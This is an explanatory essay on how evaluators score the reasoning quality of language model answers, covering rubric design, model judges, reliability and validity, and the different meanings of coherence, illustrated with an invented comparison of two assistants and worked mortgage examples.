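# Scoring the reasoning quality of language model answers, and judging whether small gains matter

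## What it means to score the quality of reasoning

A language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to a written request, called a prompt. People compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with a way of scoring the answers. Scoring is simple when each prompt has one right answer, because a program can check the model's answer against a key. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* and found that 81.3% used this method, called exact matching, for at least part of the score.

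Many questions people ask have no answer key, such as whether to fix the rate on a mortgage, why a school's exam results fell, or how far to trust a study about diet. Two good answers may recommend different things, and nobody may ever find out which was better. A reader can still tell a careful answer from a careless one, so evaluators score qualities visible in the text, like whether the steps form a coherent argument or whether the stated confidence fits the evidence.

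Requiring an answer key also limits the questions a benchmark can include. *FrontierScience* (2026), a benchmark of expert-level science, has a set of olympiad problems that end in a number or an expression, which a program can check against a key. Its research tasks are more open-ended, and each has a ten-point rubric whose pass/fail items cover intermediate steps as well as the final answer. Seven points count as a success.

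### Sound reasoning and right answers

The quality of an answer's reasoning is separate from the correctness of its conclusion, so an evaluator has to decide which one the score measures. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets the right answer, 1/4, but the method is invalid because it also turns 12/24 into 1/4. A doctor who sees typical flu symptoms during a flu epidemic and diagnoses flu has reasoned well, even if a laboratory test later reveals a rarer illness.

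Language models produce both mismatches. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports on small models trained on grade-school mathematics problems whose written steps a program can check. The share of correct answers that came with invalid steps was 0.5% (20 of 4,047) in one group of problems, 7.5% in a second, and 31.6% in a third. Some models had learned from examples that paired each problem with the steps for a different one. They still answered 82% of problems correctly on the kinds they had trained on, while writing steps that belonged to other problems.

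*EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, reports the opposite case. Of the responses from four weaker models that had a wrong final answer, up to 25% still reached every intermediate result in the reference solution. Grading only the final answer gives these responses a zero, the same score as a wrong guess.

In *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) argue that a correct diagnosis that rests on invalid or incomplete reasoning should score poorly on the parts of their scale that concern reasoning. They make clear that nobody has yet tested the scale for consistency or usefulness. They also give a caution that applies well beyond medicine, which is that the score is a judgement about the reasoning in the written response, not evidence about the process inside the model that produced it. The models with the mismatched steps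 illustrate this, since the steps they wrote can hardly have led them to the right answer.

### Constructs, rubrics and raters

Coherence cannot be measured directly. Psychologists faced the same problem with traits such as personality, and the vocabulary for dealing with it goes back to *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955). A *construct* is the quality one wants to measure, such as coherence, as distinct from the score that represents it. An *operationalisation* is the set of rules that turns the construct into a number.

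Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, split the work into stages. An evaluator starts with a loose cluster of meanings, narrows it to an explicit definition, and only then builds an instrument. Their example is text that demeans social groups. The definition might name particular patterns, such as equating a group with an animal. The instrument might be guidelines for people who count those patterns in each answer, plus a rule for adding up the counts. When people disagree about a coherence score, keeping the stages separate helps them see whether they disagree about what coherence is or about whether the instrument detects it. People with no technical training can join the argument about the definition, and Wallach and colleagues think they should.

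When there is no answer key, answers are usually scored with a *rubric*, a written set of criteria with levels or yes/no checks. A *criterion* is one thing the answer is scored on. The *rater* is whoever applies the rubric, and a language model that does this is a *model judge*.

*Reliability* is how far the scores would stay the same if other raters, or the same raters on another day, scored the answers again. *Validity* is how far the score measures the quality it is named after. Christodoulou and Wheadon, who run writing assessments for schools, illustrate the difference in *The black box of AI assessment* (2026) with a ten-word spelling test. Any two markers will agree on the mark, but the mark is a poor guide to how well a child writes. A machine that graded essays by their length would give even more reproducible marks.

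Unreliability limits validity because noise in a score weakens its correlation with everything else. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) shows that a test with a reliability of 0.40 can correlate at most √0.40, or about 0.63, with even a perfectly measured outcome. However, even a perfectly reliable score may have no validity.

A score can measure the wrong thing and still pass the usual statistical checks. In *Construct Validity of AI-Administered Cognitive Assessment*, Doleh, Somers and Chinnam (2026) had a model judge rate answers from 1 to 5 on nine dimensions, with six items per dimension. One dimension was how well a model used its tools. In an early version, its six items passed the standard check of internal consistency, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.758 against a threshold of 0.70. But the judge was marking answers down for not using tools in trials where the experiment had deliberately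 withheld them. Alpha measures how closely the items of a scale move together, so it can stay high when all six items share the same mistake. Comparing scores from trials with and without tools revealed the fault.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested for the same kind of failure. They asked model judges whether a scientific claim overreached its evidence, then made small edits to the claim. Some edits changed only the format, tone or word order, so the verdict should have stayed the same. Others widened the claim or made it more certain, for instance by deleting a hedge, and human annotators confirmed that the new wording went further than the evidence allowed. Across seven judges, the verdict held after 94.5% of the harmless edits, but it changed after only 31.9% of the edits that made the claim overreach. They point out that stability alone doesn't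 show that a judge works, because a judge that never changed its verdict would also be stable.

### Two versions of an assistant

The following comparison is invented, and no real product or study stands behind its numbers. A developer has two versions of an assistant, A and B, and gives both the same 200 prompts, five on each of 40 topics. None of the prompts has an answer key. Two raters score every answer from 1 to 5 on four constructs:

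- coherence, whether the parts of the answer fit together and follow from one another
- calibration, whether the confidence it expresses matches how likely its claims are to be true
- evidence use, whether its claims rest on evidence that supports them
- actionability, whether the person who asked could act on it

The developer averages the four and rescales the result so that 1 becomes 0 and 5 becomes 100:

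score = 100 × (average − 1) / 4

A gets 70 and B gets 72.

On the raters' own scale, those scores are 3.80 and 3.88. Each version received 1,600 ratings (200 answers, two raters, four criteria), so B's lead is equivalent to raising 128 of A's ratings, or 8%, by one level.

This gain is safer to report in points than as a percentage, because the percentage depends on where the scale starts. On a scale of 0 to 100, a rise from 70 to 72 is a gain of 2.9%. On a scale of 1 to 5, the same answers would rise from 3.80 to 3.88, a gain of only 2.1%.

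### From "B scored higher" to "B is worth preferring"

That B scored higher is a fact about 3,200 ratings. That B is worth preferring is a claim about two assistants and the people who use them. To get from the fact to the claim, the developer needs five premises:

1. The rubric captures the quality it is supposed to capture.
2. The raters apply it consistently.
3. The raters do not favour B for an unrelated reason.
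4. The difference exceeds what chance would produce.
5. The size of the difference matters to someone.

This way of laying out the argument comes from educational testing, where the psychometrician Michael Kane treated validation as checking each inference between a score and its use. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) apply the method to machine learning in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*. They argue that a measurement supports a conclusion only together with a stated set of assumptions, and they borrow Kane's analogy of a bridge, in which the inference can fail if one span fails, even if the others hold. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) quotes Kane's related point that strong evidence for one part of an argument does not make up for weakness in another. For example, ten thousand more prompts would nearly settle whether B's lead exceeds chance, but they would not fix a rubric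 that measures the wrong thing.

Accepting all five premises also demands more than accepting any one of them. Someone who gave each a 90% chance of being true, and treated them as independent, would give all five together only a 59% chance. Independence is a simplification, and validity comes in degrees anyway, but moderate doubts about several premises still leave a large doubt overall.

According to *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026), a score can reflect only the properties that the scoring checked. If the criterion for evidence use only counts citations, B can score higher by citing more, even if the citations support nothing. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) describes a small real case. Three readers applied a 100-point rubric to six essays by Korean students and 24 by language models. The models' essays had the higher total because they did better on formal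 features and organisation, but the students had the highest or joint-highest averages for creativity and natural Korean phrasing. Someone who saw only the totals could easily conclude that the models wrote better all round.

Consistency between raters is a separate issue. If one rater gives an answer 4 for coherence and the other gives it 2, the average of 3 matches neither rating, and a different pair of raters might have put A ahead. Coefficients of agreement measure this inconsistency, but they do not reveal a bias that both raters share. Suppose that B writes longer answers and both raters unthinkingly mistake length for thoroughness. Their scores could match almost perfectly even though B's whole lead is due to its word count. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) distinguishes random errors, which affect reliability, from systematic errors, which affect validity. Averaging over more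 ratings reduces random errors but not systematic ones.

The averages also depend on which 200 prompts were drawn. With a different 200, B's two-point lead might have grown, vanished or reversed. The standard error, the typical distance between a measured average and the average that unlimited data would give, indicates how much variation to expect.

Even if B still led after a million prompts, the difference might not matter. Users who read answers from the two versions side by side might not notice a difference of 0.08 of a level. The developer might still reasonably switch to B if the two cost the same to run, while a hospital that would have to retrain its staff might reasonably decide against switching.

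*A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a guide to Kane's framework, recommends gathering evidence on the most questionable assumptions in the chain, which may not be the easiest to test. Another option is to claim less. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a well-known image-classification benchmark, with new pictures collected in the same way. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their ranking stayed the same. So "B ranks above A" may be easier to defend than "B is two points better". That helps only a little when the gap is only two points, and Freiesleben and Zezulka also report that the gains between ImageNet models shrank when the pictures were labelled more carefully.

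### What published benchmarks report

Bean and colleagues give the broadest picture of how often benchmark papers supply this kind of evidence. They started with 46,114 papers from the proceedings of six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, none later than 2024. A keyword search of titles and abstracts left 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, cut those to 522, and 29 expert reviewers checked these by hand and kept 445. To test the model's screening, the researchers sorted 50 papers themselves and found that it had wrongly kept two and wrongly dropped one.

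Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested; people define "harmlessness", for example, in many ways. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so for most of these benchmarks, a reader who sees one model two points ahead of another cannot tell from the paper whether the lead is noise.

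The figure on definitions is less reliable than it looks. Two reviewers coded each of 46 papers in the review, and they agreed on whether a paper defined its construct only 53.7% of the time, when random yes/no answers would agree half the time. Corrected for chance, the agreement was 0.073, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement across all 30 questions was better, at 68.1% on average, or 0.524 after correction. The review gives no agreement figure for the question about statistical tests, though reviewers should find it easier to agree on whether a paper prints an error bar than on whether it defines "reasoning".

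Few of these benchmarks scored answers the way the A and B comparison does. Model judges contributed to the scoring in 17.1% of them, and human ratings in 13.0%. If anything, rubric scores need more support than exact matching, because the rater is another possible source of error.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark designers should define the phenomenon, measure it and nothing else, and build a set of tasks that represents it. They should acknowledge the limits of any data they reuse and prepare for contamination, where test items leak into the text that models learn from. They should compare models with statistical methods, analyse the models' errors, and argue openly for the validity of the result.

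The developer of A and B could follow most of this advice with little effort. The advice on definitions includes measuring the parts of a composite separately, which matters here because the average hides how the models differ on each criterion. A two-point lead could mean eight points on actionability and nothing on the other three criteria. It could also mean ten-point gains on two criteria and six-point losses on the other two, in which case many users would be better off with A. Following the advice on statistics, the developer would report a margin of error with the scores of 70 and 72. But none of the eight recommendations addresses how large a difference has to be to matter.

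## Turning a quality into a rubric

The developer of A and B chose to score separate criteria instead of giving one overall grade, to use five levels instead of yes/no checks, to apply the same criteria to every prompt, and to take a plain average of the scores. Any of these choices can change the size of B's lead, and some can change which version wins.

### One grade or several

A *holistic* rubric produces one overall grade, so an answer about a mortgage might get a 4. An *analytic* rubric, like the developer's, scores each dimension separately, so the same answer might get 5 for coherence and 3 for evidence. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, adds the *atomic* rubric, which reduces quality to minimal yes/no statements, such as "states what the monthly payment would be if rates rose by two points".

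*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which describes open-source software for rubric scoring, argues for scoring each criterion separately. A rater who likes an answer overall tends to give it higher scores on every criterion, and separate scoring reduces this effect. Separate scores also show which criteria raters disagree about and where a system needs work.

It is less clear whether separate criteria make scores more accurate. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compared two older model judges with human raters on school essays and on answers to instructions. It measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two raters rank everything in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite. Neither separate criteria nor an overall grade consistently produced higher agreement. On the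 instruction task, GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.536 when it gave an overall grade, 0.464 when it answered each yes/no question in a separate request, and 0.167 when it answered them all in one request, where it was heavily biased towards "yes".

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways to build an automatic grader:

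- single rubric: a model reads the whole rubric and returns a score in one request
- metaprompting: a model first rewrites the rubric with more structure and explicit scoring rules
- list of items: a model checks each required element separately, and a program adds up the results
- criteria decomposition: a model splits the rubric into a tree of weighted subcriteria
- prompt optimisation: software searches for the wording that gives the smallest error on artificial practice answers

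They tested these methods with five models on four sets of expert-scored responses, including school essays and long biology answers. The single rubric did best overall, and criteria decomposition consistently did worse than the simpler methods. Checking a list of items sometimes helped when the model was small or the list was long.

The report's headline figure is that single-rubric graders cut the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points. The comparison was with other models that also used single-rubric prompts, so the figure reflects the choice of model more than the design of the rubric. The evidence for simpler rubrics comes from the comparison between the five methods. In that comparison, though, the experts had given each essay one overall grade, so a grader that used subcriteria had to combine its separate scores to reproduce that grade.

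Human criterion scores don't closely match overall grades either. On the three essay topics that Huynh and colleagues studied, the tau between some people's overall grades and other people's criterion scores was only 0.59 to 0.68, although the two rubrics covered somewhat different qualities. The developer's better reason to keep four criteria is that they show where A and B differ.

### Graded levels or yes/no checks

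Yes/no checks are easier to get exactly right. Rao and Callison-Burch tested a model judge on 100 artificial chatbot conversations with reference labels. The judge matched the label 87% of the time on factual accuracy, the only yes/no criterion, and 38% to 58% of the time on four graded criteria. Its graded scores were within one level of the label 85% to 93% of the time, so most of its errors were small. One yes/no criterion is too few to show that the yes/no format itself is more reliable.

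A yes/no check loses information. Suppose B leads A because 8% of its ratings are one level higher. If the developer replaced the five levels with the question "does this deserve at least a 4?", only rises from 3 to 4 would count. B's pass rate would be 8 percentage points higher than A's if all the rises were from 3 to 4, but the same as A's if they were all from 4 to 5.

High agreement on two-level criteria also comes partly from having only two levels. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six set-ups of two low-cost models answer 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations and then grade all the answers. Lin measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the answers. The ICC reached 0.983 on questions with a single two-level criterion, and Lin calls this agreement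 largely automatic.

One reason is that judges cannot differ slightly on an all-or-nothing scale, so two judges who think an answer deserves 70% and 90% may both give it full marks. The other is that the scale pushes scores to its two ends, and the ICC rises when answers' scores are far apart. Chance also raises raw percentage agreement, because random ticks match half the time with two options but only a fifth of the time with five. Merging levels may therefore improve agreement without improving anyone's judgement.

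### General criteria or criteria for each prompt

A criterion like "uses evidence well" applies to any prompt, but it gives a rater little help with a particular one. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole (2026) tested how specific criteria need to be, using health questions for which physicians had written both answers and criteria. Model judges chose between a physician's answer and a bad one, using no rubric, 5 general criteria, 37 criteria shared among many prompts, or criteria specific to the prompt. The prompt-specific criteria worked best. Judges often marked the coarser ones as satisfied by both answers, which produced ties.

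That test favoured specific criteria. Dhole made the bad answers by instructing a model to satisfy criteria from unrelated prompts, so those answers were likely to miss what the actual prompt needed. The differences between A and B are probably subtler.

Specific criteria also make scores harder to compare across prompts, because each prompt has its own list. This matters less for A and B, which answer the same prompts. The larger problem is the work of writing the criteria, since at 20 per prompt the developer would need 4,000. Dhole found that criteria a model wrote unaided matched the human-written ones poorly, but matched them better when the model first saw rubrics for similar prompts.

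### ResearchRubrics

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this work by hand in *ResearchRubrics*, a benchmark for "deep research" systems, which search the web and write long reports. It has 101 prompts, on subjects from history to consumer purchases, and 2,593 criteria, with 20 to 43 for each prompt. People wrote all of them without drafts from a model, and the benchmark took more than 2,800 hours of human labour.

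Three people worked on each prompt. The first drafted the prompt and its criteria, the second gave feedback until both were satisfied, and the third reviewed the result independently and made final changes. Sharma and colleagues call these people experts, meaning they have a strong background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics and are skilled at designing tasks. They worked only on subjects they knew but were not necessarily specialists in them.

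The criteria cover explicit requests, requirements that a well-informed reader would expect without asking, synthesis of sources, use of references, communication and obedience to instructions. Each has a weight from −5 to +5. Weights of 4 or 5 in either direction mark mandatory criteria, and smaller ones mark optional criteria. Negative weights penalise faults such as false statements. A model judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion fully (1), partly (0.5) or not at all (0), and then

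score = sum of (weight × verdict) / sum of the positive weights

For example, a rubric for the mortgage question might give +5 for comparing the total cost of both options, +4 for showing the effect of a rate rise, +2 for mentioning early repayment fees and −4 for quoting a made-up interest rate. An answer that compares the costs, only half shows the effect of a rate rise, omits the fees and makes up a rate would score (5 + 2 + 0 − 4) / 11, or 27%. Without the made-up rate, it would score 64%.

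Sharma and colleagues compared the verdicts of three model judges with those of nine human annotators on 303 reports. They measured agreement with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights each type of verdict equally. The score was 0.53 to 0.57 with three possible verdicts, and 0.72 to 0.76 when "partly" was counted as "not at all". Some of that improvement is automatic, because a judge choosing between two options has fewer ways to be wrong. The three research systems ranked in the same order under both schemes.

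The wording of the criteria mattered too. Adding a few concrete examples to each criterion, such as a study or policy that would count, raised macro F1 by 0.01 to 0.04. Having a model expand and rephrase the criteria lowered it by 0.15 to 0.22. Sharma and colleagues think the expansion probably changed the criteria's meaning and emphasis. More limited rewriting may be harmless. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) detected no change in agreement with people after a model rewrote rubrics once with instructions to add no new constructs.

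### What criteria add to an official answer

The same judges regraded the answers to twelve of Lin's examination questions with less guidance, which lets us see how much the grading depended on the criteria.

| What the judges had | ICC |
|---|---|
| Criteria, levels and official answer | 0.880 |
| Official answer alone | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Removing the criteria and levels made almost no difference, but also removing the official answer lowered agreement and raised scores by 7.4% of full marks. The judges still distinguished better answers from worse ones on a mathematics question and a civics question that they could solve without the official answer. On questions that required it, the spread between writers fell to about a third of what it had been.

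Lin concludes that the official answer accounts for nearly all of the benefit. This is a problem for A and B, whose prompts have no official answer. Their developer needs a test that removes the official answer but keeps the criteria, which Lin never ran. The nearest case is the essay questions for which the examining boards publish no official answer. Even with a 26-level rubric, the judges' scores for the six writers' essays differed by no more than 4% of full marks. No human marker scored the essays, so it is unclear whether they were equally good or the judges could not tell them apart.

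### The wording of levels

The top level of a scale is often described in absolute terms, such as "no errors" or "every claim has support". A literal reader will almost never award that level, while an experienced marker may take it to mean "as good as these answers get". If nobody gives a 5, the highest score on the developer's scale of 0 to 100 is 75, and differences between very good answers disappear.

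Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found a gap that fits this pattern in ELLIPSE, a set of essays by learners of English. The top level for grammar in ELLIPSE is labelled "native-like". Across all criteria, human raters' labels fell in the top two of five levels 36.3% of the time. For each of the five automatic judges, the figure was at most 4.2%. Three of the judges were language models, and two were set-ups of Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities instead of text.

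Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the raters followed conventions missing from the written levels. They inferred this from the judges' errors and have not yet tested it by rewording the scale. Rounding also contributes, since nearly half of the human averages fell halfway between two levels and the researchers rounded these up. Another classifier, Perplexity's Decider, matched the human labels almost as often as individual raters did (51.0% against 51.4%) in one set-up with the same level descriptions. So absolute wording may be part of the explanation, but probably not all of it.

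Undefined levels cause a different problem. The Korean rubric in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* scores whether the register suits the genre from 0 to 5 but describes only 0 and 5, so each reader has to decide what a 3 means.

Scored examples can help define a rubric's levels. Huynh and colleagues gave GPT-4o a strong, a middling and a weak essay with their scores, more context, and a separate request for each criterion. On one topic, its agreement with people about word choice rose from 0.439 to 0.554. The same changes did not always help the other judge, Llama 3.1, which sometimes did better with separate requests alone.

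A criterion's wording can also affect the verdict in ways that have little to do with the answer. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict a model judge's pass/fail verdicts from the text of the criterion alone, and the classifiers did better than chance. That need not be a fault, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. So the researchers also reversed the meaning of criteria while keeping the answers the same. They expected every verdict to flip, but only 16.8% flipped for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's.

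Some of the unchanged verdicts may have been right. For example, an answer that never mentions aspirin fails both "recommends aspirin" and "advises against aspirin". The judge was also a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and a stronger one may follow criteria better. But Bagaria and colleagues also kept the criterion the same and replaced an answer written to meet it with one written to violate it. The verdict should have flipped, but it did so in only 37.7% of pairs.

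*When Rubrics Backfire* also reports that natural-looking refinements to a rubric passed standard validation but reduced judges' accuracy in the domain of interest by up to 27.9%. The developer should therefore settle the rubric's wording before scoring either version, and score both again if the wording changes later.

### Weights

Suppose answer X scores 5 on coherence and 2 on evidence, while answer Y scores 3 and 4. Which answer is better depends on how much weight the rubric gives each quality.

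| Weight on coherence / evidence | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 60 / 40 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| 50 / 50 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 40 / 60 | 3.2 | 3.6 |

The same can happen to A and B. If B's lead comes from ten-point gains on two criteria and six-point losses on the other two, the versions tie when the improved criteria have a combined weight of 37.5%, and A wins when they have less. Equal weights are also a judgement about importance, although people often use them to avoid making one.

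A criterion's official weight can also differ from its influence. The Korean panel allotted 40 points to content, 10 to organisation and 50 to expression. But on the five-point criterion for register, 70 of the 72 ratings of the models' essays were full marks, so it barely distinguished one model's essay from another's.

The weights in published rubrics sometimes look wrong. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 played five specialists who voted on whether each criterion was essential to its task. In 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics, the criteria with more votes tended to carry less weight, so an answer could fail the criteria the panel considered most essential and still score well. These are disagreements between a model and the human experts who wrote the rubrics, and the experts may have been right.

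The developer can at least choose the weights before seeing any scores, then recalculate the result under other reasonable weights. If B leads under all of them, the choice of weights hardly matters. If B leads under only some, the claim that B is better depends on a judgment about what users need.

### Combining the scores

Any weighted average lets strengths offset weaknesses. An answer that scores 5 for actionability, 4 for coherence, 4 for calibration and 1 for evidence averages 3.5, the same as one with two 4s and two 3s. For someone deciding about medical treatment, clear instructions based on no evidence may be much worse than a mediocre answer.

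One remedy is to set a minimum score, so that an answer with a 1 for evidence fails regardless of its other scores. The mandatory criteria in ResearchRubrics carry more weight but set no such minimum, so an answer can miss one and make up most of the loss elsewhere. As Sharma and colleagues point out, a score of 60% may mean dangerous gaps in the essentials or a sound answer that lacks polish. The pass mark of seven points in FrontierScience has the same limitation, since any seven points are enough to pass.

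Huynh and colleagues used a stricter rule, Pareto dominance, when they compared criterion scores with overall grades for essays. One essay beats another only if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The rule needs no weights, but it leaves many pairs undecided, including X and Y, and a single disputed score can prevent a decision.

### How much detail is worth having

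The main argument for a detailed rubric over a single overall grade is that people can inspect it. Someone who doubts a score of 70 can see which criteria the answer failed, and a specialist can object that one of the criteria is wrong.

Even when a rubric is open to inspection, people may not find its faults. Aich and colleagues planted defects in 60 rubrics, for example by deleting criteria or making them easy to game. They then asked a strong model, Claude Opus 4.8, to name the defect or say that there was none. It was right 56.7% of the time and recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. People who know the subject might do better, but openness is of little use unless somebody does the checking.

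Critics also object that a list favors qualities that are easy to write as items. "Cites three sources" is easy to write and check, but an author will think to include "notices that the question rests on a false assumption" only after spotting that assumption. Long answers also have an advantage because they touch more items. In ResearchRubrics, longer reports from two of the three systems tended to score higher, with correlations of about 0.24 to 0.28. Sharma and colleagues think this mostly reflects useful content but accept that their data cannot rule out a preference for length.

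Defenders of rubrics can answer that careful writers do include difficult criteria. Unstated requirements and the synthesis of sources accounted for 45% to 50% of the failures in ResearchRubrics, so its criteria covered more than surface features. Negative weights can also penalize padding. And a rater who gives one overall grade may well base it on length or polish.

This answers much of the objection, though raters using a list written in advance still cannot give credit for a good idea that the list's author did not think of. An inexpensive safeguard is to collect an overall grade as well, preferably from raters who have not seen the criteria. If B scores higher on the criteria but A gets higher overall grades, the developer can read the answers where the two conflict and find out whether the rubric missed something important or something irrelevant swayed the raters.

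## Coherence

The developer of A and B defined coherence as whether the parts of an answer fit together and follow from one another. That definition combines two qualities, because sentences can fit together smoothly even when the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. People also use "coherence" or "consistency" to mean that answers agree when someone rewords the question, or that probabilities obey the rules of probability. An assistant can improve on one of these four qualities and get worse on another.

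### Four meanings of the word

*Text coherence* is how well a text's sentences connect. In a coherent text, the subject changes only for a reason, the reader can tell what "it" and "this" refer to, and words like "however" mark real contrasts. Raters usually score coherence on a graded scale, such as the developer's, which runs from 1 to 5. A smoothly written sales pitch can score 5 even if its argument fails.

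*Step coherence* is whether each step of an argument follows from the question and the earlier steps. A rater splits the answer into steps, marks each one, and reports either the share that pass or whether they all do. Terse notes with a sound calculation that most readers couldn't follow would pass on step coherence but fail on text coherence.

*Consistency across rewordings* means that a model gives compatible answers to the same question in different words. An evaluator asks each wording in a separate conversation and counts the pairs of answers that agree. If three of four answers recommend fixing a mortgage rate and one advises against it, three of the six pairs agree, a score of 50%. All four answers may still have good step coherence. One might assume that the borrower will stay for five years and another that they will move next year, and each conclusion may follow from its assumption.

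A model has *probability coherence* if its stated probabilities obey the rules of probability. The chances of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, and two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is alone. An evaluator asks the model for related probabilities separately and measures how far they break a rule. If a model gives a 70% chance that interest rates will rise and a 50% chance that they won't, the total is 20 points too high. Someone who trusted both figures would pay 70p for a ticket worth £1 if rates rise and 50p for one worth £1 if they don't, and would lose 20p either way.

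A model could assign probabilities of 70% and 30% in reply to one wording of a question, then 40% and 60% in reply to another. Each pair obeys the rules of probability, but the model is inconsistent across rewordings. Coherent probabilities can also be poorly calibrated, meaning that they don't match how often the outcomes occur.

### One name for different qualities

Evaluators often give different qualities the same name. *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, 2020) examined 165 papers that reported human evaluations of language-generating systems. The papers contained 478 evaluations and used 204 names for the qualities they assessed. The researchers grouped names that seemed to mean the same thing into 71 distinct qualities. They found no definition of the quality in 279 of the evaluations.

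The figure of 71 is uncertain because the researchers often disagreed about what a paper had measured. In their last test before finalising the guidelines, chance-corrected agreement on this was only 0.12 to 0.25. They attribute the disagreement partly to papers that give too little information.

*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, reports that Howcroft and colleagues found 15 different criteria under the name "fluency". *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025) compares three papers from 2020 that all scored fluency. One gave little more than the name, another defined it as good grammar and syntax, and the third required correct grammar and correct logic, which Belz and colleagues classify as grammaticality plus coherence. Under that third definition, a system could raise its fluency score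 by reasoning better, without any change to its prose.

Their remedy is a standard list of 111 defined qualities. To place an evaluation on the list, they ask what makes a system better by that evaluation's standard. The developer of A and B would have to answer both that a better assistant writes text that is easier to follow and that it draws conclusions that follow from its premises.

### A right answer with an invalid step

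Suppose someone wants to borrow £200,000 for two years, paying only the interest. One deal charges 5% a year plus a £1,000 fee, and the other charges 5.5% with no fee. They ask an assistant which is cheaper, and it gives a fluent answer with four steps:

1. The deals charge 5% and 5.5%.
2. On £200,000, the 5% deal therefore saves £1,000 in interest each year.
3. Since its rate is lower, the 5% deal must cost less overall.
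4. The borrower should therefore take the 5% deal.

The conclusion is right, since the 5% deal costs £21,000 including the fee and the other costs £22,000. But step 3 is invalid because it ignores the fee. On a loan of £50,000, the same reasoning would still lead to choosing the 5% deal, even though it would cost £6,000 and the other would cost £5,500.

Suppose also that the assistant recommends the 5% deal in reply to all four rewordings of the question. Asked separately for probabilities, it gives a 90% chance that the 5% deal is cheaper and a 25% chance that the 5.5% deal is. The measures would then give these results:

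| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Final answer against a key | Correct |
| Text coherence, from 1 to 5 | 5 |
| Step coherence, share of steps that follow | 3 of 4 |
| Step coherence, all steps required | Fail |
| Consistency across four rewordings | 100% |
| Probability coherence | Fail, 15 points too high |

Step 4 passes because it follows from step 3. A stricter rater might fail it too because it relies on an error, which would lower the share to 2 of 4.

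Under the developer's combined criterion, one rater might give this answer a 5 because it reads well, and another might give it a 2 because the conclusion doesn't follow. Scoring the two qualities separately would remove this source of disagreement.

### Smooth text and concise text

*Rubrik's Cube* (Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues, 2025) offers a rubric for explanations that separates cohesion from coherence. It lists cohesion, the linking of sentences, under language, along with grammar and word choice, and lists coherence under content, along with conciseness and appropriateness. Raters judge each of the six yes or no, and an explanation that fails any one counts as bad. The rubric has further requirements for explanations that cite evidence or try to persuade.

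The researchers applied the rubric to explanations by people and six language models on four tasks: commonsense reasoning, spotting fallacies, reading comprehension and essay scoring. When a model's explanation was poor, the main cause was a lack of conciseness. Word choice and cohesion were rarely the cause.

This finding is about cohesion, so it doesn't show that the models' arguments were usually sound. The models were from 2024 and included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If current models link their sentences at least as well, nearly every answer will get full marks for text coherence, and that criterion will hardly separate A from B. The developer would learn more from scoring step coherence and checking for padding.

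### A judge prompt for logical coherence

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, publishes the instructions it gives to model judges. In AWS's *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5*, the prompt for "logical coherence" asks the judge to check whether the arguments in a response "follow logically from one another". The judge chooses one of five levels:

| Score | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not at all | Too many reasoning errors for the response to be usable |
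| 1 | Not generally | Some coherent reasoning, but errors make it less useful |
| 2 | Neutral/Mixed | Unclear whether the reasoning is correct |
| 3 | Generally yes | Small problems, but a reasonably well-argued main point |
| 4 | Yes | No problems |

This prompt measures step coherence. It instructs the judge to assume the premises are true and assess only the reasoning from them. A correct answer that rests on flawed reasoning "should still be penalized". The judge also looks for contradictions within the response and with earlier turns. It isn't given the model's answers to other wordings of the question, so it can't measure consistency across them. The prompt also has no check on probabilities.

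The mortgage answer could reasonably get a 1 or a 3. Its only error is in the step the conclusion depends on, which favours a 1, but the main point is right and most of the steps are fine, which favours a 3. On a scale of 0 to 100, that is the difference between 25 and 75. The middle level doesn't fit, because it describes uncertainty about whether the reasoning is correct, and here the error is clear.

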